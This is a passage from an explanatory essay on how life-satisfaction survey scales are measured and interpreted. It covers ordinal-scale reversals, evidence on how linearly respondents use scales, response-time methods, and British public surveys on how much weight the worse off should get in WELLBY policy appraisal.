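| Qatar | 15 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sweden | 24 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| United States | 26 | 23 | 21 | 21 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 36 | 30 | 25 | 19 | 9 |
| South Africa | 9 | 13 | 27 | 39 | 58 |
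| Iraq | 59 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

Nigeria's ranking moves from first to last depending on the scale. Its average is high if happiness is assumed to follow a bell curve, but its spread must be unusually wide, with many people at both ends of the fitted distribution. An observer who cares most about the happiest people will therefore rank Nigeria first, while one who cares most about the unhappiest will rank it last. Uzbekistan stays in the top eight on every scale because it combines a high average with a narrow spread.

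The two most extreme rankings are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of 0.19, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. But one of them gives extra weight to the happiest people, which no utilitarian or prioritarian would do if the bell curve measured well-being correctly. Comparing the bell curve with the two scales that have a stretched bottom is more useful for a debate about giving priority to the worse off.

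Bond and Lang's table allows this comparison for all 1,711 pairs of countries. The order is the same as under the bell curve for 92% of pairs at c = −0.5 and for 72% at c = −1.72. With bell curves, a pair that has the same order at k = 0 and k = 1.72 has it at every value in between, so everyone with a k in this range would agree on the order of about seven in ten pairs.

With moderate priority to the worse off, the ranking of countries is fairly stable, although individual countries can still move many places. At c = −0.5, a person one standard deviation worse off than another counts about 1.6 times as much, and South Africa falls from 27th to 39th. These calculations use point estimates, so some pairs of countries that keep their order may be too close to separate statistically.

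### Which findings hold for every degree of priority

If the bell curve measures well-being correctly, a group with a higher mean and a smaller variance ranks first under every utilitarian and prioritarian function. Bond and Lang don't sort their findings this way. The table applies the rule to their point estimates and ignores sampling error. The last column shows how much weight a function in the Kolm–Pollak family must give a person one standard deviation worse off, relative to the other person, for the order to reverse.

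| Finding | Higher average | Narrower spread | Weight needed to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving to Opportunity | Movers | Movers | No weight is enough |
| Marriage, men | Married | Married | No weight is enough |
| Disability | Not disabled | Not disabled | No weight is enough |
| US income growth | Poorer years | Richer years | 1.5 |
| Children, women | Without children | With children | 5 |
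| Children, men | Without children | With children | 6 |
| Women's relative decline | Earlier years | Later years | 18 |
| Marriage, women | Married | Never married | About 840 |

Utilitarians and prioritarians reach the same conclusion in the first three rows. They could disagree in the other five, but the weights show that the scope for disagreement varies widely. The claim about American income growth depends on whether someone is slightly or moderately averse to inequality. The claim about married women formally fails the test, but it would be hard to find anyone whose ethical views rank single women above married women.

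The dominance rule doesn't exactly fit the row on women's relative decline, because that row compares the change in women's happiness with the change in men's, and the rule compares only two distributions at a time. The weight of 18 is where Bond and Lang's estimated trend in the difference between women's and men's happiness changes direction.

This sorting differs from Bond and Lang's own summary. They found that only two results hold on every log-normal scale no more skewed, in either direction, than American wealth: disabled people are less happy than others, and married women are happier than unmarried women. The result for married men fails when the top of the scale is mildly stretched. That is a good reason to doubt the result if the scale is uncertain, but not if people disagree only about how much priority to give the worse off.

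German data support some of these results but reverse the British finding about children. Kaiser and Vendrik fitted bell curves with unequal spreads to nearly 558,000 answers. People with higher incomes, married people and people living with children all had a higher average and a narrower spread, while unemployed and disabled people had a lower average and a wider spread. All five comparisons therefore pass the test.

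The German result for children is weak, however. When Kaiser and Vendrik followed the same people over time and controlled for other circumstances, living with children had almost no effect on average life satisfaction. Conclusions about parenthood depend at least as much on the country studied and the people compared as on the social welfare function.

### If the bell curve is not the true scale

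The sorting treats the bell curve as the true scale, which the survey answers can't justify. Suppose true well-being is exp(0.5h), where h is well-being on the bell-curve scale. An increase in h then adds more true well-being when h is already high. On this scale, single men have a higher average than married men, because 0.5 is above the reversal point of 0.32.

If the top of the scale is wider than a bell curve implies, a utilitarian would rank single men first. A prioritarian using an Atkinson function would agree only if α, the degree of inequality aversion, were below about 0.36. At α = 1, the function takes the logarithm of well-being, which undoes the stretch and puts married men ahead again. The ranking of married men above single men, which held under the bell curve, therefore depends on inequality aversion in this case.

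If higher steps on the scale are instead worth less than lower ones, the findings that pass second-order dominance, including those on Moving to Opportunity, married men and disability, would still pass, because that kind of change preserves second-order dominance. But a utilitarian might then have to change their mind about US income growth, where a small correction to the scale has the same effect as giving a small amount of priority to the worse off.

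*Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) proposes using response times to detect differences between people who give the same answer. They reason that someone far from the line between "happy" and "unhappy" decides quickly, while someone close to it hesitates. In an online survey of about 8,000 people, those who called themselves "very happy" in a follow-up question had answered the initial question, whether they were happy or unhappy, faster than those who chose "moderately happy". The same pattern appeared across questions about satisfaction, preferences, trust and politics.

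When a question has only two possible answers, response times can show that one group is happier on every scale if, within any given time, a larger share of that group has answered "happy" and a smaller share has answered "unhappy". Liu and Netzer could rank the averages in all their comparisons of satisfaction with work and social life, but in only some of their comparisons of happiness with life overall. The bell curve may therefore be a reasonable approximation for some questions, but there is no strong reason to favor it for overall happiness, the subject of several findings in the table.

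The sorting also assumes that the groups use the answers in the same way, which Bond and Lang rejected wherever they could test it. Differences in reporting can distort the spread as well as the average. If married men avoid extreme answers more than single men do, their well-being will look less spread out than it is, and they could pass the test for that reason alone. Disabled people seem to need less well-being to give the highest answers, so the true gap for disability is probably larger than estimated.

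## Evidence on how people use answer scales

Bond and Lang's stretched scales fit the survey answers equally well, so researchers can't tell from the answers alone which scales are credible. They have therefore asked people how far apart the answers are, compared ratings of height with measured height, and timed how long people take to reply. The results suggest that most people use a scale from 0 to 10 in roughly equal steps. There is less evidence that different people use it in the same way.

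### The case for linear use

In 2008, the economist Andrew Oswald asked people to mark their height on a line from "very short" to "very tall", relative to others of their gender. Plant reports that the marks correlated at 0.8 with measured height and that the relationship was effectively a straight line. In an earlier study by Bernard van Praag, people placed labels from "very bad" to "very good" on a scale from 1 to 1,000 and spaced them about evenly.

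Plant also argues that respondents who want researchers to understand them have to guess how other people read the scale. The obvious guess is equal steps between the realistic extremes, just as two strangers who have to meet in New York without arranging a place might both try Grand Central Station at noon. Someone who used a curved scale couldn't tell the researcher how curved it was. This gives people a reason to use numbers linearly, but the argument is less convincing for labels such as "pretty happy", which don't suggest any particular spacing. Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that people use scales roughly linearly, but they acknowledge that departures from linearity seem larger when there are only three answers, as in the GSS.

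Height is also an easier case than happiness, because people can see it and know its units. Two other studies look at well-being itself. Alan Krueger and David Schkade measured people's moods twice, a week apart, and found that the changes were about the same size at every level. Plant argues that on a strongly curved scale, the changes would look much smaller at one end. But that argument holds only if real moods vary equally at every level, which nobody can check without a linear measure. Kaiser and Oswald found that the chance that people later quit is nearly linear in their reported satisfaction with jobs, housing and health. The answers are therefore useful for prediction, but the chance of quitting need not be linear in how people feel.

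Even if people's answers were perfectly linear in their well-being, it wouldn't follow that social value is linear in well-being. The manager of the counselling service could still give the free place to Ruth instead of Carl, but only for prioritarian reasons.

### How unequal the steps are

In the June 2026 version of *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Caspar Kaiser and Anthony Lepinteur measure how far a scale departs from equal steps. Take a question with K possible answers, and let Δ be the list of K − 1 gaps between adjacent answers, scaled so that they add up to 1. The measure is

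C = SD(Δ) / max SD(Δ),

where SD is the standard deviation and its maximum is √(K − 2)/(K − 1). C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole scale. With three answers, C is simply the difference between the two gaps. If the lower gap is 1.5 times the upper one, the gaps are 0.6 and 0.4 and C is 0.2.

To find realistic values, Kaiser and Lepinteur surveyed 1,127 British and American adults online in April 2026. After rating their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, respondents moved a slider for each answer between the endpoints, so that the distances between answers matched how they had understood the scale. The sliders started in random positions, which alone would give a C of about 0.3. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17. Kaiser and Lepinteur corrected this figure for people who didn't move the sliders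 far enough, and counted people as linear if their sliders were nearly evenly spaced and they said they had meant to space them equally.

About 36% of these respondents intended the steps on the scale to be equal, another third had a C below 0.2, and very few had a C above 0.5. Education and ethnicity were weakly related to C, and other personal characteristics were hardly related to it.

The table compares the slider result with other methods. In one, Kaiser and Lepinteur told a randomly chosen group to treat the steps as equal and compared their answers with everyone else's. In another, from a master's thesis by J. Correa Mackliff, people stated the size of each step directly. The last two repeat Oswald's approach.

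| Method | Respondents | Average C |
|---|---|---|
| Sliders | 883 | 0.17 |
| Stated size of each step | 508 | 0.12 |
| Instruction to use equal steps | 584 | 0.12 |
| Own height, rated and actual (two surveys) | 1,147 and 976 | 0.14 and 0.14 |
| Own weight, rated and actual (two surveys) | 1,147 and 976 | 0.17 and 0.24 |

Kaiser and Lepinteur reject exactly linear use of the scale because all their confidence intervals for C exclude zero. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because C can't be negative, so careless slider movements and sampling error both push it up.

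They also call the departures mild and treat values of C up to about 0.20 as plausible, but such values allow considerable curvature. If the five lowest steps on a 0 to 10 scale are each three times as wide as the five highest, C is only 0.17. The counselling manager's curve, with k = 0.2 per point, has a C of 0.19. If everyone used the scale that way, a utilitarian would also give the place to Ruth.

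However, C doesn't show which steps are wide. A scale whose steps shrink steadily has the same C as one with the same steps in a random order. Kaiser and Lepinteur found no clear pattern in which kinds of people widened which steps, so many individual departures from equal steps may cancel out in a group's average. They couldn't establish the shape of the typical curve.

The plausible range also applies only to measurement. Taking the square root of answers from 0 to 10 gives a C of 0.25, which is more curvature than the average respondent's scale has. This is a reason to doubt the square root as a correction for unequal steps between answers, but it is not a reason to doubt it as a way of giving priority to the worse off.

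### Which published results survive

Kaiser and Lepinteur then tested how much published research depends on assuming equal steps between answers. They searched 30 leading economics journals for studies of individual well-being published between January 2010 and May 2025 and found 97. They could reproduce 73 of them, with 1,610 regressions and 28,522 coefficients. For each coefficient, they looked for the least curved scale that would change its sign.

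When no gap has to shrink to zero, the lowest C that reverses a coefficient β is

C* = |β| / [L√((K − 2)V)].

L is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. The variable's effect at each cut in the scale is the change in the share of people answering at or below that cut, and V is the variance of these effects. A result is therefore easy to reverse if the overall effect is small and the effects at different cuts vary a lot.

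For example, the coefficient on American income growth is −0.028 when the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, and its effects at the two cuts are −0.025 and +0.054. This gives a C* of 0.36, about twice the average from the slider experiment. But that experiment used eleven answers, and people may space three verbal answers less evenly.

The table shows how many results would change under at least one increasing scale. The first row covers all the coefficients, and the other two cover results that the original papers discuss in the text.

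| What can change | C up to about 0.2 | Any increasing scale |
|---|---|---|
| The sign | 25% | 60% |
| A significant result becomes insignificant | 15% | 24% |
| An insignificant result becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

The 25% does not estimate how many findings are wrong, because the search chooses the most damaging scale for each coefficient separately, and no single scale would reverse them all. Also, 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the papers never printed. Of the results that the papers discuss and that were significant at the 5% level, almost none change sign on a plausible scale.

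Statistical significance is less robust. About 95% of results originally significant at the 0.1% level stay significant at the 5% level on every increasing scale, but about 85% of results with original p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 can lose significance when C is between 0.15 and 0.20. Results from natural experiments, randomised trials and policy reforms are harder to reverse than others with the same t-statistic.

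These problems also affect measures of risk aversion and trust. For 41% of the well-being coefficients in the five leading economics journals, some increasing scale can reverse the sign, compared with 56% for risk aversion and 58% for trust.

The ratio between the effects of unemployment and household income is much less stable than the signs of the effects. Kaiser and Lepinteur recalculated this ratio for nine studies, and its average can range from −2 to −5 on plausible scales and from −1 to −10 if any increasing scale is allowed. Because income is measured in logarithms, a ratio of −2 means that an unemployed person's household would need about 7 times its income to make up for the loss in well-being, while −5 means about 148 times.

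The range is narrower within a single large dataset. If the steps on the answer scale are assumed to be equal, 1.2 million American answers from 2008 to 2017 imply that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need another $226,000 a year to compensate for unemployment. With C at 0.2, that figure can range from $186,000 to $312,000.

### Differences among people who give the same answer

Kaiser and Lepinteur tested how much differences within an answer category matter by asking British respondents for a whole number from 0 to 10 and then for their exact position on a continuous slider. Age, income, unemployment and other characteristics had nearly the same estimated effects on both measures, and none of the differences between the estimates was statistically significant.

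This is good evidence that rounding to whole numbers does little harm. It doesn't answer Bond and Lang's concern about the open-ended top and bottom categories, because the slider also stops at fixed limits. It also doesn't show that differences within a category are harmless on a three-answer scale, where each category covers a much wider range of well-being.

Liu and Netzer's response times offer another way to look inside the categories. When a question has two possible answers, they write a person's response time as

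t = c(|h − τ|),

where h is latent well-being, τ is the cut-off between "unhappy" and "happy", and c is an unknown decreasing function. Suppose that 40% of group A and 30% of group B have answered "happy" within two seconds. If both groups share the same c and τ, then 40% of A and 30% of B are at least a certain distance above the cut-off. The distance is unknown, but it is the same for both groups. Repeating the comparison for every response time, and for the "unhappy" answers, shows whether A first-order dominates B.

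Liu and Netzer also give a weaker condition for ranking averages. At every response time, A's lead over B in "happy" answers must be at least as large as its excess of "unhappy" ones. Extra quick "happy" answers can then make up for extra quick "unhappy" ones. This assumes that equally quick answers on either side are equally far from the cut-off, and it gives both distances the same weight. A utilitarian can accept the equal weighting, but a prioritarian would give more weight to the very unhappy.

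The researchers tested the method on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, in spring 2022. The final sample had 3,744 people who chose between two answers to each question and 3,724 who chose between three. Since some people read and click faster than others, they divided each response time by the time that person took to state their marital status.

Quick answers were linked to more extreme follow-up answers in all 28 comparisons, and the link was significant at the 1% level in 25. Without the adjustment for individual speed, it was significant in only 7. About 40% of the answers came from suspiciously similar internet addresses, but the main results were similar without them.

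Married people passed both conditions for higher work satisfaction than unmarried people. For overall happiness, men passed the condition for a higher average than women, but there were signs of a group of very unhappy men (p = 0.083 for the dominance condition). If both sexes use the answers the same way, a utilitarian could therefore rank men above women, while a prioritarian might hesitate to do so. People earning $40,000 to $70,000 passed both conditions against people who earned less, but people earning more than $70,000 passed neither against the middle group.

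Passing a condition means that the data don't contradict it, but doesn't prove that it holds. The method also fails if one group thinks harder than another about happiness questions but not about marital status questions, because the adjustment wouldn't remove that difference.

Liu and Netzer couldn't use response times to rank any pair of groups when the question had three possible answers. As someone's well-being rises through the middle category, they move away from one cut-off and towards the other, so the same response time can indicate two different levels. Liu and Netzer recommend two-answer questions whenever researchers can record response times. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) extend the theory by working out which properties of a hidden variable response times can reveal.

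### Differences between people

All the methods so far assume that groups share the same cut-offs or the same average scale. Bond and Lang tested this assumption on questions with more than three possible answers. The British survey, for example, has seven possible answers, separated by six cut-offs. Fixing two of these sets the origin and unit of the scale, and the other four should then match between groups that use the scale in the same way. Bond and Lang rejected the hypothesis that the cut-offs match in every case they could test.

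The test also assumes that well-being follows a bell curve in both groups, so it could fail because that assumption is wrong. Still, the differences can be informative, such as the lower cut-offs that people with disabilities use for the highest answers.

Vignettes are the usual way to correct for such differences. Respondents rate the life of an imaginary person as well as their own. One vignette describes John, a 63-year-old widower with a heart problem, little spare money and grandchildren who visit regularly. If respondents in country A rate John's life half a point higher than those in country B, a simple correction subtracts half a point from country A's ratings of their own lives.

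Plant reviews two studies that use this method. Angelini and colleagues applied it to European countries, and Denmark fell from first place to third. The average correction was about 0.2 on a five-point scale, or half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. A correction of that size could reorder the top of the 2026 World Happiness Report ranking, where about one point separates Finland from 22nd-placed Saudi Arabia, but it is far too small to close the gap between European countries scoring around 7 and countries scoring around 3.

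Montgomery found that women worldwide report slightly higher life satisfaction than men, 2.95 against 2.93, but that their average would fall to 2.91 if they used men's cut-offs. (Plant's introduction describes this reversal the other way round.) Both the original gap and the change are small. Oparina and Srisuma's estimate for Britain, which used a different method, agrees with Montgomery's result.

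Vignettes can correct for differences in how people use a scale only if everyone imagines the same life and rates it by the standards they use for their own. About 30% of German respondents thought John, a widower in one vignette, was satisfied or very satisfied, and 20% thought he was dissatisfied or very dissatisfied. Some of them may disagree about how bad it is to be a widower, and the correction would wrongly treat that disagreement as a difference in scale use. In a pilot study that Plant cites, people agreed more about how to rank the vignettes when the descriptions included the characters' feelings.

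Benjamin and colleagues use calibration questions, in which all respondents rate the same things, such as images. Suppose one person rates two images 3 and 7, and another rates them 4 and 6. The second person's ratings are half as far from the midpoint of 5, so their 7 for life satisfaction corresponds to a 9 from the first person. Two such questions are enough to correct for differences in scale use if those differences are linear, meaning that people only shift or stretch the scale.

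The method requires people to use the scale for happiness the same way they use it for the images. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite evidence from Benjamin and colleagues that scale use is a fairly stable personal trait. But the correction also assumes that each person's scale is linear, and the slider experiment suggests that many people's scales are not. Kaiser and Lepinteur propose combining the correction with their own limits on curvature in future work.

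### Changing standards

People may also change how they use a scale. Suppose someone's well-being rises from 6 to 7.2 in fixed units, while the best life they can imagine rises from 10 to 12. If they answer in proportion to that maximum, they will say 6 both times. A country could become happier this way without any change in its average answer, which is one possible explanation for the Easterlin paradox. In a 2022 article, Fabian calls the problem "scale norming" and argues that it undermines the use of life-satisfaction data for welfare analysis.

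People's memories offer a partial check on whether their standards for answering change over time. Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik showed members of a long-running German survey nine pictures of how life satisfaction might change and asked which was most like their own life. The choices broadly matched the answers people had given over the years. Plant considers a stable scale the simplest explanation. If people's standards had changed, they would have had to misremember in a way that happened to fit their old answers, or mentally return to their old scale. However, the match was only approximate, and the nine pictures couldn't capture small changes in standards.

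Kaiser used a dataset in which people rated their present and past lives and said whether things had improved. About 6,000 of 75,000 people gave contradictory answers, such as saying life was better although their rating had fallen. Even when Kaiser attributed every contradiction to a change in how people used the scale, none of the estimated effects changed sign. This is reassuring for estimates of the usual influences on well-being over one year, but people's standards could shift much more over several decades.

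Plant also points out that people's reported well-being recovers fully after bereavement but only partly after disability or unemployment. If people routinely adjusted their scales after major events, one might expect a full recovery from each, though some events could change standards more than others. Bond and Lang estimated lower cut-offs for disabled people, which suggests that part of the apparent recovery from disability may be a change in reporting.

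### Causal effects when people report differently

Researchers can sometimes avoid correcting individual scales by comparing groups formed at random. Goff (2022), in *Causal identification with subjective outcomes*, gives the example of lottery players. Winners and losers include the same mix of strict and generous raters, apart from sampling error, so differences in reporting don't bias the comparison. This assumes that winning doesn't change how people use the scale and that a person's answer never falls when their well-being rises.

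Goff shows that the difference in average answers is then a weighted combination of the prize's effects on individuals, with no negative weights. Suppose the question is whether people are satisfied, strict raters say yes if their well-being is above 7 and generous ones if it is above 5, and winning adds one point to everyone's well-being. The prize changes the answers only of strict raters who started between 6 and 7 and generous ones who started between 4 and 5, so the difference in average answers doesn't reflect anyone else's gain.

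If the prize affects everyone in the same direction, the answers show which direction it is. If it is positive, every utilitarian and prioritarian function ranks the outcome as better, since some people gain and nobody loses. If some people gain and others lose, the answers may not show even whether average well-being rose, because the people near the cut-offs may not be typical. Prioritarians have a further problem, because the weights depend on where people's cut-offs are and not on how badly off they are.

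Goff's conditions are harder to meet outside experiments. People with less schooling are more likely to choose the endpoints or the middle of a scale, so comparing them with graduates mixes differences in reporting with differences in well-being. Randomly giving some people more education would solve this only if education didn't change how they use the scale.

The size of an effect is harder to establish than its direction. Goff finds that researchers can meaningfully compare the effects of two variables that change continuously, such as income and air pollution. Comparing income with an all-or-nothing change, such as losing a job, is less reliable. Even if everyone's scale is linear and offers many answers, the estimated effect of losing a job relative to that of income can be too large by a factor of up to two. In Goff's simulations, the distortion was severe only when the effects were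 implausibly large.

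## How much weight the public gives to the worse off, and what that changes in policy

A government that puts a price on well-being has to choose a social welfare function, even if only implicitly. Since 2021, Britain has had an official price for the WELLBY, which is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. In two recent surveys, researchers used different methods to ask British adults how much a point matters at different levels of life satisfaction. In both, people gave extra weight to the worse off, which the official method doesn't do, but the estimates of that weight differ widely between the surveys.

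### The official value of a point

HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. According to HACT, a British housing charity, the low figure comes from the value the government already puts on a year of healthy life, and the high figure comes from estimates of how income affects life satisfaction. A programme that raises life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years has a benefit of £2,600 (0.2 × £13,000) per participant per year.

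These figures still apply. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026), whose current version took effect in February, defines the WELLBY in the same way and refers analysts to the supplementary guidance for its value. When an MP asked in June whether the Treasury would update that guidance, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, cited the 2021 document and announced no revision, according to Hansard's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026).

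A policy's well-being benefit is £13,000 times the net number of points gained, regardless of who gains or loses them. This is the utilitarian function expressed in pounds. HM Treasury acknowledges the measurement assumptions behind it: that going from 3 to 4 adds as much utility as going from 7 to 8, and that a point is worth the same to everybody.

The UK government gives extra weight to money that goes to poorer people. The weight is the national median income divided by the group's median income, raised to the power 1.3, so a pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group with half the national median income as for a group at the median. The government justifies this by the diminishing marginal utility of income, which is a utilitarian reason.

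The 2021 guidance uses both methods in a worked example about a youth employment programme. A participant who finds work gains £10,456 a year in income, which the weight of 2.4 then in use raises to £25,094. Having a job also adds 0.46 points of life satisfaction beyond the effect of the income, and HM Treasury values these at £5,980 without any weight. Weighting only the income is consistent for a utilitarian, because the weight converts pounds into well-being and the points already measure well-being. A prioritarian would want a further weight on both amounts if the participant was badly off.

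### Asking the public for weights

Layard and Oparina asked people for such weights directly in a YouGov survey in August 2025. The 2,068 respondents first rated their own life satisfaction. They then read that over half of people in the UK answer 7 or 8, about a quarter answer 9 or 10, and about one in 20 answer 4 or lower. They also read that limited budgets force policymakers to set priorities. The survey fixed the importance of moving someone from 2 to 3 at 100. For each higher step, respondents chose a number from 0 ("not at all important") to 100 ("very important").

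The table shows the median answers and the weights from two formulas. The Atkinson weights use Layard and Oparina's estimate of α = 0.48. The Kolm–Pollak weights use k = 0.1 per point, which gives nearly the same weight to the highest step.

| Step | 2 to 3 | 3 to 4 | 4 to 5 | 5 to 6 | 6 to 7 | 7 to 8 | 8 to 9 | 9 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 100 | 83 | 80 | 72 | 69 | 60 | 50 | 49 |
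| Atkinson, α = 0.48 | 100 | 82 | 72 | 64 | 59 | 55 | 51 | 49 |
| Kolm–Pollak, k = 0.1 | 100 | 90 | 82 | 74 | 67 | 61 | 55 | 50 |

The standard error of α is only 0.013, but other reasonable ways of analysing the answers change the estimate by much more than that. Including the fixed step lowers α to 0.39, and keeping 353 answers of zero, which the main analysis drops, lowers it to 0.42. An ordinary regression, which estimates the mean instead of the median, raises it to 0.62.

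About 21% of respondents said the questions made no sense to them at all, and their α was −0.10. Among the 27% who said the questions made complete sense, α was 0.61. People who struggled tended to give every step the same importance, so Layard and Oparina suggest that 0.48 may understate the public's inequality aversion. A convinced utilitarian would also have given equal answers, but presumably wouldn't have found the questions meaningless. An estimate based only on people who understood the task may not represent everyone's views, because they were better educated on average.

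Inequality aversion also depended on how satisfied people were with their own lives. For those who answered 7 or lower, α was between 0.48 and 0.57. It was 0.32 for those at 8, 0.24 at 9 and 0.14 at 10. The sample was much less satisfied than the population described in the survey's introduction. About 20% of respondents rated their lives at 4 or lower, and only 10% at 9 or 10. A sample as satisfied as the national population would probably have produced a lower overall α.

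### Two policies that change places

Layard and Oparina illustrate the effect of the weights with two policies that cost the same. Policy A moves 1,000 people from 2 to 3, and policy B moves 1,500 people from 8 to 9. With equal weights, B is better, by 1,500 points to 1,000. With the median weights, which are 100 for the move from 2 to 3 and 50 for the move from 8 to 9, A is better, by 100,000 to 75,000.

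Under the Atkinson formula, A ranks first if 4^α is greater than 1.5, which means an α above about 0.29. The estimates for most groups of respondents are higher, but those for widowed people (0.17) and people who rated their own lives at 9 or 10 are lower, so these groups would choose B.

The survey gives only relative weights, so to compare benefits with costs, an analyst has to choose which step is worth £13,000. The table shows the benefits in pounds if each gain lasts a year.

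| Weights | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | £13.0 million | £19.5 million |
| Median answers, with 7 to 8 worth £13,000 | £21.7 million | £16.3 million |
| Median answers, with 2 to 3 worth £13,000 | £13.0 million | £9.8 million |

If each policy cost £18 million, only B would be worth its cost in the first row, only A in the second and neither in the third. The second row seems the most natural choice because the average British answer is between 7 and 8, but the survey doesn't establish which row to use.

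### Choosing between gambles

*Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment* (Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues, 2025) estimated the weights from choices under risk. The researchers recruited 300 British adults through Prolific, an online research platform, and call the sample "quasi-representative" in the version published in 2026. Participants read descriptions of five people, ranging from one with a job they love and a close family to one who is lonely and too ill to work. The median ratings of these people's lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2.

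Participants then chose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the personal version, a medical decision would leave them with one of the described lives. In the societal version, they took the role of policymakers and chose between an equal outcome for everyone and a policy that would make some people better off and others worse off. They knew the policy would affect them too, but not whether they would gain or lose.

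Suppose that someone is indifferent between a certain 6 and a gamble with probability p of a 4 and probability 1 − p of an 8. Under expected utility theory,

u(6) = p × u(4) + (1 − p) × u(8),

so the step from 4 to 6 is (1 − p)/p times as large in utility as the step from 6 to 8. The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell as low as 1 in a million until the participant accepted. If someone refused at 1 in 2 but accepted at 1 in 5, Cooper and colleagues took a value in between, 0.32, which gives a ratio of 2.2. The next two possible ratios were 6.1 and 30.6, so the method is coarse.

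In gambles that didn't involve death, the median ratio was 2.2 for every personal choice and 6.1 for every societal one. When each participant's gambles were averaged, the medians were 2.2 for personal choices and 4.0 for societal ones. About 79% of participants were averse to personal risk, 87% were averse to inequality, and 73% were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. Inequality aversion was unrelated to political views, with a correlation of −0.05.

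Cooper and colleagues then used these choices to summarise life satisfaction in the UK, which averaged 7.45 in official data. They calculated the equally distributed equivalent in four ways.

| Choices used | Mean of participants' utilities | Median participant |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 6.99 | 6.80 |
| Societal | 6.53 | 5.69 |

The first column accounts for the strength of people's preferences, rescaled so that everyone has equal influence. The second gives the level at which half the participants would prefer equality to the actual distribution. The societal choices are more relevant to a social welfare function, and they imply that perfect equality would be worth a loss of between 0.9 and 1.8 points in average life satisfaction.

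Layard and Oparina's weights imply a much smaller sacrifice. Their respondents' own answers average about 6.2, and the square root function gives an equivalent of about 5.8. The difference is only 0.4 points, even though their sample contained many more dissatisfied people than the official data do.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

If moving someone from 2 to 4 counts as 100, moving someone from 8 to 10 counts as 54 in Layard and Oparina's survey. They calculate that in the gambling study the move from 8 to 10 counts as about 2, 7 or 13, depending on how one combines the participants' answers. The 13 includes a correction for how people treat small probabilities.

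The lowest of these figures comes from applying the median ratio of 4.0 repeatedly along the scale. If each two-point step is worth four times as much as the next one up, the step from 2 to 4 is worth 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much as the step from 8 to 10. Any exaggeration in a single gamble therefore compounds. A ratio of 2.2 would give a result of about 11.

People also tend to treat small chances as larger than they are. In a standard model, a typical person treats a 10% risk of a bad outcome as if it were about 23%. Someone who is indifferent at a 10% risk would appear to value the lower step nine times as much as the upper one, but the corrected ratio is about three. When Cooper and colleagues applied this correction, the gaps between the UK average and its four equivalents shrank from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74. With a more extreme correction, the gaps were at most 0.36 points. Researchers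 have not measured how people treat chances below 1 in 100, so these corrections are extrapolations.

The gambles also involve possible losses compared with a certain outcome, whereas Layard and Oparina asked only about gains. People often care more about a loss than about an equal gain, so the gambles make them look more averse to inequality than they are. The vivid descriptions of the worst lives may have had a similar effect.

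The rating method could be biased in the other direction. Someone who gives the top step a 49 may mean that it is moderately important, not that it is worth 49% as much as the step from 2 to 3. If people use sliders loosely, the differences between their answers will be too small. Layard and Oparina note a similar pattern in research on incomes. When people judge transfers from richer to poorer people, α is usually between 0.1 and 0.5, but when they choose between whole societies, it ranges from 1 to over 3.

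Policy A is better than policy B under the weights from either study, but the two sets of weights would lead to different choices in other cases. In another of HM Treasury's illustrations, one support programme costs £3,158 per WELLBY and another costs £1,000. Suppose the more expensive programme helps people whose life satisfaction is 2 and the cheaper one helps people at 8. The more expensive programme is worth choosing only if its participants' gains count at least 3.2 times as much as those of the other group. Layard and Oparina's median weights give a ratio of 2, which is too low, but even the lowest estimate from the gambles gives nearly 8.

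### Moral priority or unequal steps

A respondent who gives less importance to the higher steps may be a prioritarian, or may be a utilitarian who thinks those steps add less well-being. Layard and Oparina treat life satisfaction as cardinal in their analysis, but they asked respondents to apply their own understanding of what each level represents, so respondents may have allowed for unequal steps. It is therefore safest to apply the weights to the original answers, because an analyst who first corrected the scale for unequal steps could count the same belief twice.

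The steps would not have to be very unequal to account for all the weights. On Kaiser and Lepinteur's measure, which is 0 for equal steps, the eight median weights score about 0.09, compared with 0.17 for the average person in their slider experiment. The survey therefore can't rule out that the public is utilitarian, but this comparison doesn't prove it, because Kaiser and Lepinteur's respondents showed no common tendency to make the lower steps wider.

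This ambiguity could also explain why very satisfied people appear less averse to inequality. They may care less about the worse off, or they may think, from experience, that going from 9 to 10 is a large improvement.

The gambling study provides better evidence of moral priority, because the same people made choices for themselves and for society. If they valued the lower steps more only because those steps were larger, the two sets of choices should match, but the median ratio was 4.0 for society and 2.2 for personal choices. The difference may have explanations other than concern for the worse off. Cooper and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful with other people's lives because they don't know what those people would want. The personal and societal gambles also described different situations, one medical and one political.

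### Where the scale's zero is

To estimate α, Layard and Oparina treat an answer of 0 as zero well-being. The Atkinson weight on a small gain is proportional to 1/w^α, where w is the distance from the point of zero well-being, so moving that point changes every weight. The table compares a gain for someone at 3 with the same gain for someone at 9. The last column gives the α that would reproduce the survey's median weights of 83 for the person at 3 and 49 for the person at 9.

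| Answer that means zero well-being | Weight at 3 relative to 9, if α = 0.48 | α that fits the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Five points below the scale | 1.3 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.7 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.27 |

The same survey answers therefore fit an α of 0.27 or 0.94. An analyst who used the survey's α of 0.48 but placed zero at 2 would give someone at 3 about 50% more relative weight than the respondents did.

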